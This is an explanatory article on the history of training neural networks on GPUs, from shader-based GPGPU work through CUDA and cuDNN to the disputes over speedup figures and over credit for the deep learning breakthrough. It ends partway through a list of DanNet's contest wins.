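# Training neural networks on GPUs: from GPGPU experiments to the CUDA era

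## How a neural network is run on a graphics chip

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does the same arithmetic on many pixels at once. Its first market was video games. Between 2004 and 2014, researchers moved from running and training neural networks on ordinary processors (CPUs) to using GPUs, because a network needs much the same kind of arithmetic as drawing a picture. Early attempts used general-purpose computing on GPUs (GPGPU), in which programmers had to write every calculation as a drawing command. In 2007, the American chip maker NVIDIA released CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs in a C-like language without graphics commands. In 2012, AlexNet, a network trained on GPUs, won the ImageNet image recognition contest.

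A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a non-linear function such as the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training uses examples to adjust the weights, while inference runs the network with its weights fixed.

### The arithmetic of a layer

Take a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next. A layer with N inputs and M units has M × N weights, which fit in a matrix W with one row per unit. Now put L examples side by side as the columns of a second matrix, X, with N rows. The forward pass through the layer is

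Z = WX + B, then Y = f(Z),

where B holds the biases and f is the non-linear function. Each entry of WX is an inner product: multiply the N weights of one unit by the N values of one example, pair by pair, and add up the results.

Training also needs backpropagation, the method that computes how much each weight contributed to the error. It runs from the last layer to the first. Suppose that D is an M × L matrix that records, for each unit and each example, how strongly the error responds to a small change in Z. Two more products follow:

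- WᵀD carries the error back to the layer's inputs, where the layer below picks it up (after multiplying by the slope of its own f).
- DXᵀ is an M × N matrix with one entry per weight, summed over all L examples. The update subtracts a small multiple of it from W.

NVIDIA's *Linear/Fully-Connected Layers User's Guide* lists the same three computations, each as a product of two matrices. Each takes M × N × L multiplications and about as many additions, so a training step takes roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass. The computation for everything else in the layer, such as the biases and the sigmoid, grows only with the size of the matrices and soon becomes a small part of the total.

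Matrix products suit a fast chip because they reuse data. Two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices hold two million numbers, but their product takes a billion multiplications, so each number is used a thousand times. With a single example (L = 1), the chip fetches each weight from memory and uses it only once, which is one reason programmers process examples in batches. Batch size still matters on much later hardware. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs on an A100 GPU, NVIDIA estimates that memory rather than arithmetic limits speed at batch sizes of 128 and below.

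### A chip for pixels

Each entry of a matrix product can be computed independently of the others, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can compute them all at the same time. GPUs have many arithmetic units because they were designed to compute the colors of pixels, and the color of one pixel does not usually depend on the color of its neighbor.

*NVIDIA Tesla* (Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues, 2008) describes GPUs before 2006 as having two separate sets of processors. Vertex processors placed the corner points of each triangle on the screen. Fixed circuits then worked out which pixels the triangle covered, and pixel processors colored them in. There were about three pixel processors for every vertex processor. A shader is the small program that such a processor runs for each corner point or pixel. NVIDIA's GeForce 3 introduced programmable vertex shaders in 2001, and the Radeon 9700,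 from rival ATI, followed in 2002 with pixel shaders that used 24-bit floating-point numbers. The floating-point pixel shaders mattered more for neural networks because NVIDIA's first GPU, in 1999, had handled pixels with fixed integer circuits, which are of little use for weights like 0.0137.

Shaders read their data from textures. In a game, a texture is an image, such as a brick pattern, that the chip draws onto a wall. The hardware stores this image as a grid of numbers, so a texture can also hold a matrix.

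### Oh and Jung's rectangle

Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung of Soongsil University in Seoul combined these pieces in a program that looked for text in images. For every pixel, a multilayer perceptron took gray values from the surrounding 11 × 11 window and classified the pixel as text or non-text. The hidden layers had 30 units each. Processing one image meant running the same small network many times, so Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, collected the windows into a large matrix X to process them together. Their card, a Radeon 9700 PRO, allowed textures up to 2,048 entries across.

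The matrix product itself came from a graphics programming book of the year before. It goes like this:

1. The program writes W into one texture and X into another.
2. It tells the GPU to draw a rectangle that covers the whole screen. The screen stands for the result, with M rows and L columns of pixels.
3. The vertex shader runs for the four corners only. It gives each corner two addresses, one for a row of W and one for a column of X. The upper left corner gets the first row and the first column, the upper right corner the first row and the last column.
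4. The hardware fills in the addresses between the corners, as it would for brick on a wall. Pixel (i, j) ends up with row i of W and column j of X.
5. The pixel shader computes the inner product of that row and that column and writes it out as the pixel's "color".
6. A second full-screen rectangle adds the biases and applies the sigmoid.
7. The finished picture becomes a texture again, and serves as the input of the next layer.

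Step 5 could take several drawing passes, depending on how many operations and texture reads the card allowed in one shader. Once the textures were created, the GPU could run all the layers without the CPU.

Oh and Jung report a time of 11.743 for the CPU. On the GPU, creating the textures took 0.469, the matrix multiplication 0.030 and the sigmoid 0.031. They print no unit and do not name the CPU. The GPU total is 0.530, a 22-fold gain, which they call 20-fold. Texture creation took 88% of the GPU's time, and the arithmetic alone ran about 190 times faster than the whole CPU version. The bottleneck had therefore moved from the arithmetic to formatting the data and transferring it to the GPU. The GPU's classification of the pixels was "almost the same" as the CPU's. Rounding in the 24-bit shaders may explain the difference, though Oh and Jung do not discuss it.

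Oh and Jung's paper contains no training, although later accounts often cite it as the start of neural network training on GPUs. They set out to speed up what they call the testing stage, with weights already in place, and they list "GPU-aware learning algorithms" as a subject for further research. The rectangle trick could also work for training, since WᵀD and DXᵀ are matrix products too, but somebody still had to write the shaders for them. Gauntt (2010) describes a similar program, a multilayer perceptron that Rolfes built in the same year as the Seoul program from a mix of graphics calls and hand-tuned GPU assembly code.

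### From Brook to CUDA

Few people who wanted to multiply matrices knew how to set texture coordinates, so Ian Buck, a doctoral student at Stanford, worked on a language that would hide the graphics details from programmers. In *Brook for GPUs*, Buck, Foley and colleagues (2004) extended C with a few constructs for applying the same operation to many data items, and wrote a compiler that translated Brook programs into GPU code. They tested it on five applications, including two standard linear algebra routines, image segmentation and ray tracing. The Brook versions ran about as fast as hand-written GPU code and up to seven times faster than the CPU versions.

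Buck then took the idea to NVIDIA. The Next Platform dates the move to 2004, but Buck, in 3DTested's *Exclusive Interview*, recalls joining in 2005 to start CUDA with one other engineer. NVIDIA (2006) announced CUDA on November 8, 2006, along with the GeForce 8800 graphics card. A public beta of the programming kit followed in February 2007, and the first full release came later that year. The GeForce 8800 was an ordinary consumer product. Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006) lists the two cards in the series at $599 and $449 and identifies hardcore gamers as the initial market.

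The GeForce 8800 replaced separate vertex and pixel processors with a single pool of identical cores, largely for graphics reasons. Large triangles had left the vertex processors idle and small ones had left the pixel processors idle, but the new cores could do both jobs. Cores general enough to run any shader were also nearly general enough to run any program, which, according to Lindholm and colleagues, made parallel computing on the chip possible. The chip had 128 cores in 16 groups of eight, each group with its own 16 kilobytes of fast memory.

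*Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA*, an ACM Queue article by Buck and three co-authors, explains how to program the GPU. The programmer writes a kernel, an ordinary C function that describes the work of one thread, such as computing one entry of a matrix. The GPU runs thousands of threads with the same code, and each thread uses its own number to find its share of the data. Threads form blocks of up to 512, and the blocks form a grid. All the threads in a block run on the same group of cores, where they can wait for each other and exchange results. Separate blocks must not rely on each other, so that the hardware can run them in any order and the same program works on both small and large chips.

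The two main kinds of memory are global and shared. Global memory is the large store on the graphics card, open to every thread, but a read from it can take hundreds of clock cycles. Shared memory is the small, fast store on the chip, open only to the threads of one block. Brook had no equivalent of shared memory. Its kernels could not depend on each other, and neither could pixel shaders.

Shared memory reduces the number of reads from global memory needed to compute a matrix product. In the usual scheme, as NVIDIA describes it, the GPU divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a block. If the tiles were 16 × 16, with one thread per entry, threads working alone would each read 16 weights and 16 inputs from global memory for every 16 multiplications. Instead, the block copies a 16 × 16 piece of W and a 16 × 16 piece of X into shared memory, with each thread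 copying one number from each piece. The threads wait until the copy is complete, do their 16 multiplications using the numbers in shared memory, and move on to the next pair of pieces. Each thread therefore makes two reads from global memory for every 16 multiplications instead of 32. The two pieces together occupy 2 of the 16 kilobytes of shared memory.

The order of the reads also matters. The hardware runs threads in bundles of 32, called warps, whose threads execute the same instruction together. University of Illinois Chicago's *Memory Coalescing Techniques* describes the ideal case, called coalesced access, in which thread 0 reads location n, thread 1 reads location n + 1, and so on up to thread 31, and the hardware combines all 32 reads into a single access. If a matrix is stored row by row but the threads of a warp read down a column, the locations are far apart and the hardware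 has to make many separate accesses. A similar penalty applies when the threads of a warp take different branches of an "if", because the warp then runs the branches one after another. Dense matrix products hardly ever branch, which is another reason they suit the chip.

With CUDA, the CPU and GPU still had separate memories, and a program had to copy its data across before it could start, the step that had dominated Oh and Jung's timings. During training, the weights can stay on the card from one step to the next, which reduces the copying. Jung's group soon switched from shaders to CUDA in *Neural Network Implementation Using CUDA and OpenMP* (Jang, Park and Jung, 2008).

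### Convolution as a matrix product

A convolutional network (CNN) slides the same small filters over all positions of an image. It therefore needs far fewer weights than a multilayer perceptron, but applying the filters at every position takes a lot of arithmetic. In *Performance Analysis of GPU-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2016) timed training iterations of four well-known CNNs and found that the convolutional layers took 86% to 94% of the time. Fast matrix multiplication can speed up these layers only after the sliding-filter operation is rewritten as a matrix product.

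The standard way to compute a convolution as a matrix product, which Chellapilla and colleagues published in 2006, is to unroll the image. For example, a 5 × 5 filter fits in 24 positions across and 24 down a 28 × 28 pixel image, 576 in all, and covers a patch of 25 pixels at each position. Unrolling copies each patch into its own column, producing a matrix with 25 rows and 576 columns. The filters form a second matrix, with each filter's 25 weights in one row. A single multiplication of the filter matrix by the patch matrix applies every filter at every position. With 20 filters, the product has 20 rows of 576 numbers, and each row is one filter's 24 × 24 output image.

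Unrolling takes extra memory because the patches overlap. A pixel in the middle of the picture appears in 25 columns, and 784 pixels become 14,400 numbers. Real networks need far more memory. One layer that researchers used as a benchmark in 2014 took 128 images at a time, each with 96 feature maps (the outputs of the previous layer's filters) of 64 × 64, and applied 9 × 9 filters. Its input occupies about 200 megabytes in single precision. Unrolled, it takes up about 12.5 billion bytes, nearly the whole memory of a 12-gigabyte Tesla K40, a high-end NVIDIA card of the time. A program can unroll one image at a time instead, but the matrices are then smaller and may not use the GPU fully.

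cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of ready-made GPU routines for neural networks, was an answer to this problem and to a more mundane one. Every research group was writing and re-tuning its own convolution code for each new generation of chips. Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *cuDNN*, took as their model BLAS, the standard set of linear algebra routines, of which heavily tuned versions exist for each kind of processor. They considered two alternatives to unrolling. Direct convolution can be very fast, but it needs special code for many combinations of filter size, image size and batch size. The Fourier transform cuts the number of operations, but the filters must first grow to the size of the image, which again eats memory.

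cuDNN uses the unrolled matrix without ever storing the whole of it. A tiled matrix product only needs a small piece of each matrix at any moment, so cuDNN builds each piece from the original image in on-chip memory just before using it. To do this, each thread must work out which pixel to read. In the 28 × 28 example, counting from zero, suppose a thread needs row 13, column 100 of the unrolled matrix. Column 100 is the patch whose corner lies at row 4, column 4 of the image, because 100 = 4 × 24 + 4. Row 13 is the value two down and three across within the patch, because 13 = 2 × 5 + 3. The thread therefore reads pixel (6, 7). Division is slow on a GPU, so cuDNN replaces these divisions with multiplications and bit shifts. While the cores work on one pair of tiles, the chip fetches the next pair.

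On the K40, Chetlur and colleagues measured the library at 0.8 to 2.25 times the speed of cuda-convnet2, a direct convolution code by AlexNet's first author, Alex Krizhevsky. The advantage was largest for small batches. The library ran at 1.0 to 1.41 times the speed of the convolution code in Caffe, a popular framework for CNNs. It reached 23% to 35% of the chip's peak speed, so even code by NVIDIA's own engineers left most of the arithmetic units' capacity unused. On the newer GTX 980, the same routines reached 30% to 51% without any changes by the user, as the library was intended to allow.

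For a whole training run the gain was more modest than for the best single layers. Caffe with cuDNN trained a standard network 1.36 times as fast as Caffe without it, which means 26% less time. (The published times, 290,106 against 213,431 for 200 iterations, carry the label "seconds". Milliseconds seems far more likely, since 200 iterations would otherwise have taken over three days.)

The first version of cuDNN needed no auxiliary memory at all, according to its makers. That did not last. When Li and colleagues compared seven convolution codes on a K40, they used the third version, and its peak memory use was no lower than Caffe's:

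| Code | Method | Peak GPU memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| cuda-convnet2 | direct | 125–2,076 |
| Caffe | unrolling | 136–3,809 |
| cuDNN, version 3 | unrolling, on chip | 155–3,810 |
| fbfft | Fourier transform | 1,632–10,866 |

They conclude that cuDNN by then used extra memory to run faster. cuDNN was the fastest of the unrolling codes in most settings. Facebook's fbfft was faster on filters larger than about 7 × 7, but on a large network it needed more memory than most users had.

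CUDA now supports more than 1,000 specialized libraries, according to Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20* (2026), and NVIDIA (2025) still lists cuDNN among those for deep learning. cuDNN now covers more than convolution. NVIDIA's *v1.22.0 release* notes describe routines for attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind current language models.

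## How much faster the graphics chips were

A speedup is the running time of a baseline, meaning a specific processor running specific code, divided by the running time on the GPU. Oh and Jung did not name the processor behind their 20-fold figure. Over the next few years, researchers who trained networks on GPUs reported speedups from 1.3-fold to about 140-fold. A group at the Swiss institute IDSIA reported 40-fold for one kind of network and 10- to 60-fold for another.

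These figures suggest that GPUs trained networks tens of times faster than CPUs, but much of the gain may have come from comparing carefully tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code. A few of the papers timed the same network against both untuned and tuned CPU code, so readers can work out how much difference the CPU tuning made.

### Plain code and tuned code

In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard wanted to speed up handwriting recognition, where training could take three weeks or more for some languages. They trained a two-layer network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, using about twenty shaders for the forward pass, backpropagation and weight updates. They kept the weights on the graphics card because its connection to the CPU was slow, especially when sending data back to the CPU, and they sent images to the card in groups of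 1,000. A network with N hidden units does about 3N multiplications and additions for each number transferred, so a small network leaves the GPU idle while data is transferred. They put the minimum size needed to avoid this at 300 hidden units.

The baseline was their own plain code on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. They also ran the network on the same CPU with Intel's Math Kernel Library, a tuned version of BLAS. The last three columns give training speed as a multiple of the plain code's:

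| Hidden units | Plain CPU code (images per second) | Intel's library | NVIDIA GeForce 6800 Ultra | ATI Radeon X800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 600 | 165 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 7.0 |

The abstract's speedup of "over 3X" is the NVIDIA card's result against plain CPU code with 1,000 hidden units. Compared with Intel's library, the card was only 1.5 times as fast at that size, about even at 600 units, and slower at 200. The plain code was slow because backpropagation needs the transpose of the weight matrix, and the code read the matrix from memory in an order that used the CPU's cache poorly. Intel's library transposes the matrix in small blocks, which roughly doubled the training speed. Inference needs no transpose, and the library sped it up by only 10%.

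The ATI card was the fastest, but it calculated with 24-bit numbers. Training adds many tiny corrections to each weight, and at this precision some of them are lost to rounding. The network it trained made about twice as many errors as the one trained on the CPU, so Steinkraus and colleagues marked the card's training speeds as unusable. For inference, the card was as accurate as the CPU and up to 3.4 times faster.

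The GPU code had handicaps too. Neither manufacturer had published how its cache worked, so the programmers had to guess. They also updated the weights after every image, which rules out the large matrix products that suit a GPU best.

The next paper from Simard's group, *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006), combined unrolling with a tuned BLAS, which made the CPU code 2.4 to 3.0 times faster. Its GPU version, still written in pixel shaders, is the earliest CNN on a GPU that the later papers cite. It was 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than the original code. If the low ends of the two ranges come from one network and the high ends from another, the GPU version was only 1.3 to 1.4 times faster than the tuned CPU code.

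### Hundredfold gains

Much larger speedups appeared after the release of CUDA. Lahabar, Agrawal and Narayanan (2008), in *High Performance Pattern Recognition on GPU*, trained a network with 484 inputs, 128 hidden units and 10 outputs on up to 56,000 images of handwritten digits. They compared a GeForce 8800 GTX with, again, a 3 GHz Pentium 4. Fifty passes through the full set took 1,414 seconds on the CPU with FANN, a neural network library, and 9.8 seconds on the GPU with CUDA. They report a speedup of 120 to 140 times over FANN and 90 to 110 times over MATLAB. Their shader version took 20 seconds on the same card, so CUDA itself roughly doubled the speed.

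FANN was an easy baseline to beat. The layer sizes give the network about 63,000 weights, and training takes roughly four operations per weight per image, so FANN was doing about half a billion operations per second. That is about one operation every six clock cycles, although the processor had instructions that work on four numbers at once.

The two programs' networks also differed in accuracy. After 200 passes through 32,000 images, FANN's network was right 84% of the time and the GPU's 82%. With 1,000 passes, the GPU's network reached 89% in 113 seconds, which was still 31 times faster than the 3,472 seconds FANN had needed to reach 84%.

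Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, redesigned a CNN to fit the chip. Their filters measured 8 × 8 pixels and moved two pixels at a time, which combined convolution and the shrinking layer that normally follows it into one step. Each block of threads kept a narrow strip of the image in shared memory and replaced two rows at a time, so the GPU used each pixel 128 times per fetch. Training one of their largest networks took 34.1 milliseconds per image on a GeForce GTX 285 and 3,751.8 milliseconds on the CPU, a 110-fold difference. Across network sizes, the speedup ranged from 95 to 115 times. Scherer, Schulz and Behnke (2010) described it as "two orders of magnitude" in the conference version, published under the same title.

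The CPU program ran as a single thread on a Core i7 940, which has four cores. Each core can also work on four numbers at once, if the programmer or the compiler arranges it. One core working on one number at a time has a sixteenth of the chip's peak speed, so perfect CPU code could have cut the GPU's speedup from 110 times to about 7. Real code would have cut it by less, and the compiler may already have provided some of the gain.

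Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig (2010), in *Performance and Scalability of GPU-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much the GPU's speedup depends on the CPU code it is compared with. They wrote one version of a CNN library in plain C++, one in C++ with Intel's tuned libraries, and one in CUDA. The CPU was a Core i7 860 and the GPU a GeForce GTX 275, in a system that cost about €900. On LeNet-5, a well-known CNN for reading digits, the GPU was 3.9 times faster than the plain code and 2.2 times faster than the tuned code with 32 × 32 pixel images. With 104 × 104 pixel images, it was 23.7 and 8.3 times faster. On a second, simpler CNN, the GPU was 3.3 to 7.3 times faster than the plain code and 1.8 to 3.1 times faster than the tuned code.

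On the largest images, tuning made the CPU code nearly 3 times faster, and the GPU was 8 times faster than the tuned code. The GPU's advantage grew with the size of the network against every CPU baseline, so it is hard to attribute to bad CPU code. The program also didn't use the GPU fully, because it trained on one image at a time and returned control to the CPU after every operation.

### Raina, Madhavan and Ng's 70-fold speedup

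Poor CPU code cannot so easily explain the best-documented of the large speedups. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained deep belief networks, which learn from unlabeled examples one layer at a time. Each layer is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a set of visible units x and a set of hidden units h with a matrix of weights w between them. In the simplest version every unit is either on or off, with these probabilities of being on:

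P(h | x) = sigmoid(b + wᵀx) and P(x | h) = sigmoid(c + wh),

where b and c are biases. To train it, the program computes the hidden units from a real example, uses them to reconstruct the visible units, and computes the hidden units again from the reconstruction. It then changes each weight by

η(⟨xh⟩ for the data − ⟨xh⟩ for the reconstruction),

where η is a small learning rate and the angle brackets stand for an average over the examples. The rule strengthens connections that are more active on real data than on the network's own reconstructions. With 192 examples at a time, nearly all of this is matrix multiplication.

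Raina and colleagues kept all the weights and biases in the card's memory throughout training and copied the examples over only occasionally, in large chunks, because transfers were slow. As an example, they reported that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, with only 0.5% of that spent on arithmetic. That percentage must be wrong, because the product takes two billion operations, and doing them in 0.1 milliseconds would require about twenty times the card's peak speed. A CUDA program does not wait for the GPU to finish a calculation before continuing, so they may have timed only how long it took to start the multiplication. The speedups do not depend on this figure because they come from total running times, including all transfers.

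The GPU was a GeForce GTX 280 with 240 cores and one gigabyte of memory. The baseline was the 3.16 GHz dual-core CPU in the same machine, running Goto BLAS, the faster of two highly tuned libraries that they tried. The times are for one million examples:

| Visible × hidden units | Weights (millions) | CPU, both cores (seconds) | GPU (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 | 497 | 38.6 | 12.9 |
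| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 | 2,987 | 184 | 16.2 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 36.9 | 93,586 | 1,376 | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45.1 | 125,381 | 1,726 | 72.6 |

The speedup more than quadruples between the second row and the third. The arithmetic grows in step with the number of weights, so running times should do much the same. From the 1,024 × 4,096 model to the 4,096 × 11,008 model, the weights grow 10.8-fold and the GPU's time 9.4-fold, but the CPU's time grows 42-fold. If the CPU's time had grown only as fast as the weights, the largest model would have taken it about 32,100 seconds, and the speedup would have been about 19 instead of 73. (This is a calculation from the table, not a result that Raina and colleagues report.)

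They attribute the rising speedup to the GPU, because large matrices give it more blocks of threads, so it can work on some while others wait for memory. This fits the GPU's times, which grew slightly less than the number of weights. It does not account for the CPU's slowdown, which they leave unexplained. A full cache is not an obvious cause, because the second model's 4.2 million weights already take up 17 megabytes, more than desktop processors of the time could cache.

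Their other experiments gave smaller gains. In a network where each group of hidden units saw only one patch of the image, the work broke up into many small matrices and the GPU was about 10 times faster. For sparse coding, which describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks, it was 5 to 15 times faster than optimized MATLAB code. They measured a speedup of more than 100-fold only for a convolution, where the baselines were a plain C program and a MATLAB routine.

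The 70-fold gain was still real for anyone using that machine and that library. The largest model took 29 minutes per million examples on the GPU and more than a day on the CPU, and the researchers wanted to use tens of millions of examples. They trained a four-layer network with 96 million weights, while the published deep belief networks they list had between 1.6 and 3.8 million.

### Intel's rebuttal and NVIDIA's reply

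A year later, twelve Intel engineers tested claims of 100-fold GPU speedups. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) compared a GTX 280 with a quad-core Core i7-960 on 14 computations that offer plenty of parallel work, including matrix multiplication, image convolution, sorting and collision detection for games. They used the best code they could write or find for both chips. Their timings left out copying data to and from the GPU, an omission that favors the GPU.

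Across the 14 tests, the GPU was 2.5 times faster on average. The raw results confirm that this is a geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very large ratio than the ordinary mean, which is 3.6. The GPU did best on collision detection, at about 15 times the CPU's speed, because it could use its texture-lookup circuits. It was slower than the CPU on sorting and on a physics solver. None of the tests trained a neural network, but they included the two operations that matter most for one. The GPU was 3.9 times faster at matrix multiplication and 2.8 times faster at convolution.

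The chips' specifications also limit how much faster the GPU could be. The GTX 280 could do at most 933 billion operations per second, and only if every unit was busy with the right mix of instructions. The Core i7 could do 102 billion. The GPU's memory delivered 141 gigabytes per second and the CPU's 32. With equally good code on both, the GPU could be at most about nine times faster at ordinary arithmetic, or about four and a half times faster at work limited by memory speed. Most of a hundredfold gain over this CPU must therefore come from something else. Lee and colleagues blame mainly unoptimized CPU code, but also comparisons with weak CPUs, such as laptop chips. They found a 5-fold speedup for a fluid simulation, compared with the 114-fold reported earlier, and 1.9-fold rather than 50-fold for multiplying sparse matrices.

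Their matrix multiplication result also helps explain the puzzle in Raina and colleagues' table. Training a restricted Boltzmann machine takes about ten operations per weight per example, so the dual-core CPU was doing about 14 billion operations per second on the 1,024 × 4,096 model and only 3.6 billion on the largest model. Intel's library reached 94 billion on four cores of nearly the same clock speed. If two cores had reached half that rate, the largest model would have taken under three hours per million examples instead of 35, and the GPU would have been five to six times faster. This estimate favors the CPU because it counts only the matrix products and assumes the efficiency of a newer chip. The hardware alone probably made the GPU between 5 and 20 times faster in that experiment.

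Andy Keane, NVIDIA's general manager for GPU computing, responded in a blog post. According to bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs* (2010), he mocked Intel for announcing at a conference that its competitor's chips were "only up to 14 times faster". He also objected, TechSpot reported, that Intel had tested NVIDIA's previous generation of GPU rather than the current one, Fermi. Tom's Hardware's *Intel: GPUs Only 14x Faster Than CPUs* quotes a complaint that it was unclear what code Intel had run. VizWorld reproduced a passage in which Keane conceded that not every application gains 100-fold, but said that hundreds of developers had seen gains of that size.

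Both companies had chips to sell, so outside assessments are useful. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, Vuduc, Chandramowlishwaran and colleagues (2010), in *On the limits of GPU acceleration*, tuned CPU and GPU versions of three scientific computations and described their paper as a small "wet blanket" for the enthusiasm about GPUs. At Berkeley, Anderson, Catanzaro and colleagues (2011), in *Considerations When Evaluating Microprocessor Platforms*, accepted that tuned code shrinks the gap to about 2.5-fold but criticized Intel's method. Intel had compared a GPU released in June 2008 with a CPU released in October 2009, which was almost a full chip generation later and used a newer manufacturing process. Intel had also not said which data sets it used. This could decide the result for sparse matrices, since other researchers had found a 35-fold performance difference on a single GPU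 just from storing the same matrix in another format.

The complaint about dates is fair, and a newer GPU would have raised Intel's average. The complaint about data matters little for neural networks, because the speed of a large dense matrix product barely depends on the numbers in the matrices.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Anderson and colleagues settle part of the dispute by distinguishing the speedup a developer gets from the speed ratio between two chips. A developer whose old program runs 100 times faster after being moved to a GPU may not care whether rewriting it for the CPU would have achieved some of that gain. But it is misleading to quote that figure as the ratio between the chips. In one of their examples, a speech recognition program ran 10.5 times faster on a GTX 280 than on one core of a Core i7. A parallel version ran 3.4 times faster on all four cores than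 on one, so the GPU was about 3 times faster than the whole CPU.

A fair comparison requires tuned code on both chips that uses every core and the instructions that handle several numbers at once. Both chips should train the same network, with the same batch size, to the same accuracy. The ATI card in 2005 shows why accuracy matters, since its sevenfold speedup came with twice the errors. The timing should cover the whole job, including transfers, unless the data would be on the card anyway. The GPU's lead also depends so much on the size of the network that a speedup figure means little unless the size is given.

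The age of the software matters as much as the age of the chips. Intel and NVIDIA had the same argument again in 2016, with the roles reversed. According to TOP500 News, Intel said its Xeon Phi processor trained networks 2.3 times faster than GPUs. Ian Buck, by then a vice president at NVIDIA, replied that Intel had used GPU results from 18-month-old software. Digital Engineering 24/7 quotes Buck as saying that with a newer version of Caffe, the same four GPUs trained AlexNet 30% faster than four Xeon Phi servers. If both companies' figures are right, new software alone had made those GPUs about three times faster, which is as large as the difference between CPU and GPU in many of the careful comparisons.

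Price and power use need to be comparable too, or at least stated. Strigl and colleagues noted that their computer drew nearly twice as much power when training ran on the GPU. At 8.3 times the speed of tuned CPU code, the GPU would have needed about a quarter of the energy for the same training. At 2.2 times the speed, as with their smallest images, it would have saved hardly any energy.

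## Who deserves credit for the breakthrough

By 2009 several groups had trained neural networks on GPUs, but few computer vision researchers used neural networks. A few years later nearly all of them did. Two teams can claim credit for that change. At IDSIA, near Lugano, Jürgen Schmidhuber's team won four image contests in 2011 and 2012 with GPU-trained CNNs. Schmidhuber calls these networks DanNet, after Dan Cireşan, who wrote the GPU code. At the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, which won the much larger ImageNet contest in the fall of 2012.

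IDSIA won contests before Toronto did, but Toronto's win persuaded the field. People mostly disagree about how much credit each achievement deserves and how much either team relied on earlier work.

### A plain network and five days of training

In backpropagation, the error signal tends to shrink at each layer it passes back through, so the early layers of a deep network hardly learn. The usual remedy in the late 2000s was unsupervised pre-training, the layer-by-layer method that Raina and colleagues used for their deep belief networks. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether plain backpropagation really failed on deep networks or just needed more time.

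They trained five multilayer perceptrons, with two to nine hidden layers, on the 60,000 training digits of MNIST. Before each pass through the data, their program deformed every image by rotating or slanting the digit by up to 15 degrees (7.5 for 1s and 7s, which look alike), changing its size slightly, and adding random distortions that imitate an unsteady hand. They therefore rarely trained a network on the same image twice, so it could not simply memorize the training set. Deforming all the images took 93 seconds on the CPU, so they moved the slowest part to the GPU as well.

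The largest network had 12.1 million weights. After 114.5 hours of training on a GTX 280, it misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The GPU ran the forward and backward passes about 40 times faster than the CPU, on which the same training would have taken roughly 190 days. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that handling several numbers at once could make a CPU at most four times faster. Even if their CPU code had none of that speedup, adding all of it would only have cut the training time to about seven weeks.

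The best earlier error rates on MNIST were 0.39%, for a CNN with pre-training, and 0.40%, for a CNN without it. Classifying four more digits correctly is too small a lead to be reliable, although Cireşan and colleagues call it significant. It matters more that a plain network, with no filters and no pre-training, did as well as the specialized ones.

Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, goes further and calls the 0.35% error rate three times better than the 1.2% of a pre-trained network that Hinton and Salakhutdinov published in 2006. But he also reports that plain backpropagation reached only 0.95% when the training images had small shifts and no other distortions. Most of the threefold gain therefore came from the deformed images. The GPU still deserves some credit, since an endless supply of new images is only useful with enough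 computing power to train on them.

### DanNet and its four contests

The CNN version followed in January 2011. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) describes CUDA code in which each block of threads computes one output image of a layer, with one thread per unit. The backward pass was harder to program. Each unit passes its share of the error to many units in the layer below, so if every thread sent out its own contributions, many threads would write to the same place at once. The IDSIA code instead gives each unit in the lower layer a thread that finds which units above used that unit's output, then collects the error from them.

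Earlier GPU programs hard-coded the network's layout to suit the chip. IDSIA's program let the user choose the number of layers, the filter sizes and the connections, which made it practical to try many designs.

Small networks ran a little over 10 times faster on the GPU than with compiler-optimized CPU code, and very large ones more than 60 times faster. One pass through NORB, a set of stereo images of objects, took 35 minutes on the GPU and over 35 hours on the CPU. Expert tuning of the CPU code would probably have narrowed the gap, but the GPU still saved the researchers a lot of time. They averaged their best NORB result over 100 training runs of about five passes each, which would take 12 days on a single GPU and two years on the CPU.

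The networks set records on NORB, with 2.53% error, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with 19.51%. The NORB experiments also show that speed was not always enough. Without shifted training images and a fixed layer of contrast filters, the same network had an average error of 7.86%, far worse than the previous record of 2.87%. (NORB is an odd case, with only five example objects per class in the training set, and Cireşan and colleagues found that the filters made little or no difference on the other two sets.)

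Then came the contests, which Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution*, lists as follows:

| Contest | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ICDAR | Reading Chinese handwriting | May 2011 |
| IJCNN | Recognizing traffic signs | August 2011 |
| ISBI | Outlining nerve cell structures in microscope images | March or May 2012 (he gives both) |
| ICPR | Finding dividing cells in breast cancer tissue | September 2012 |

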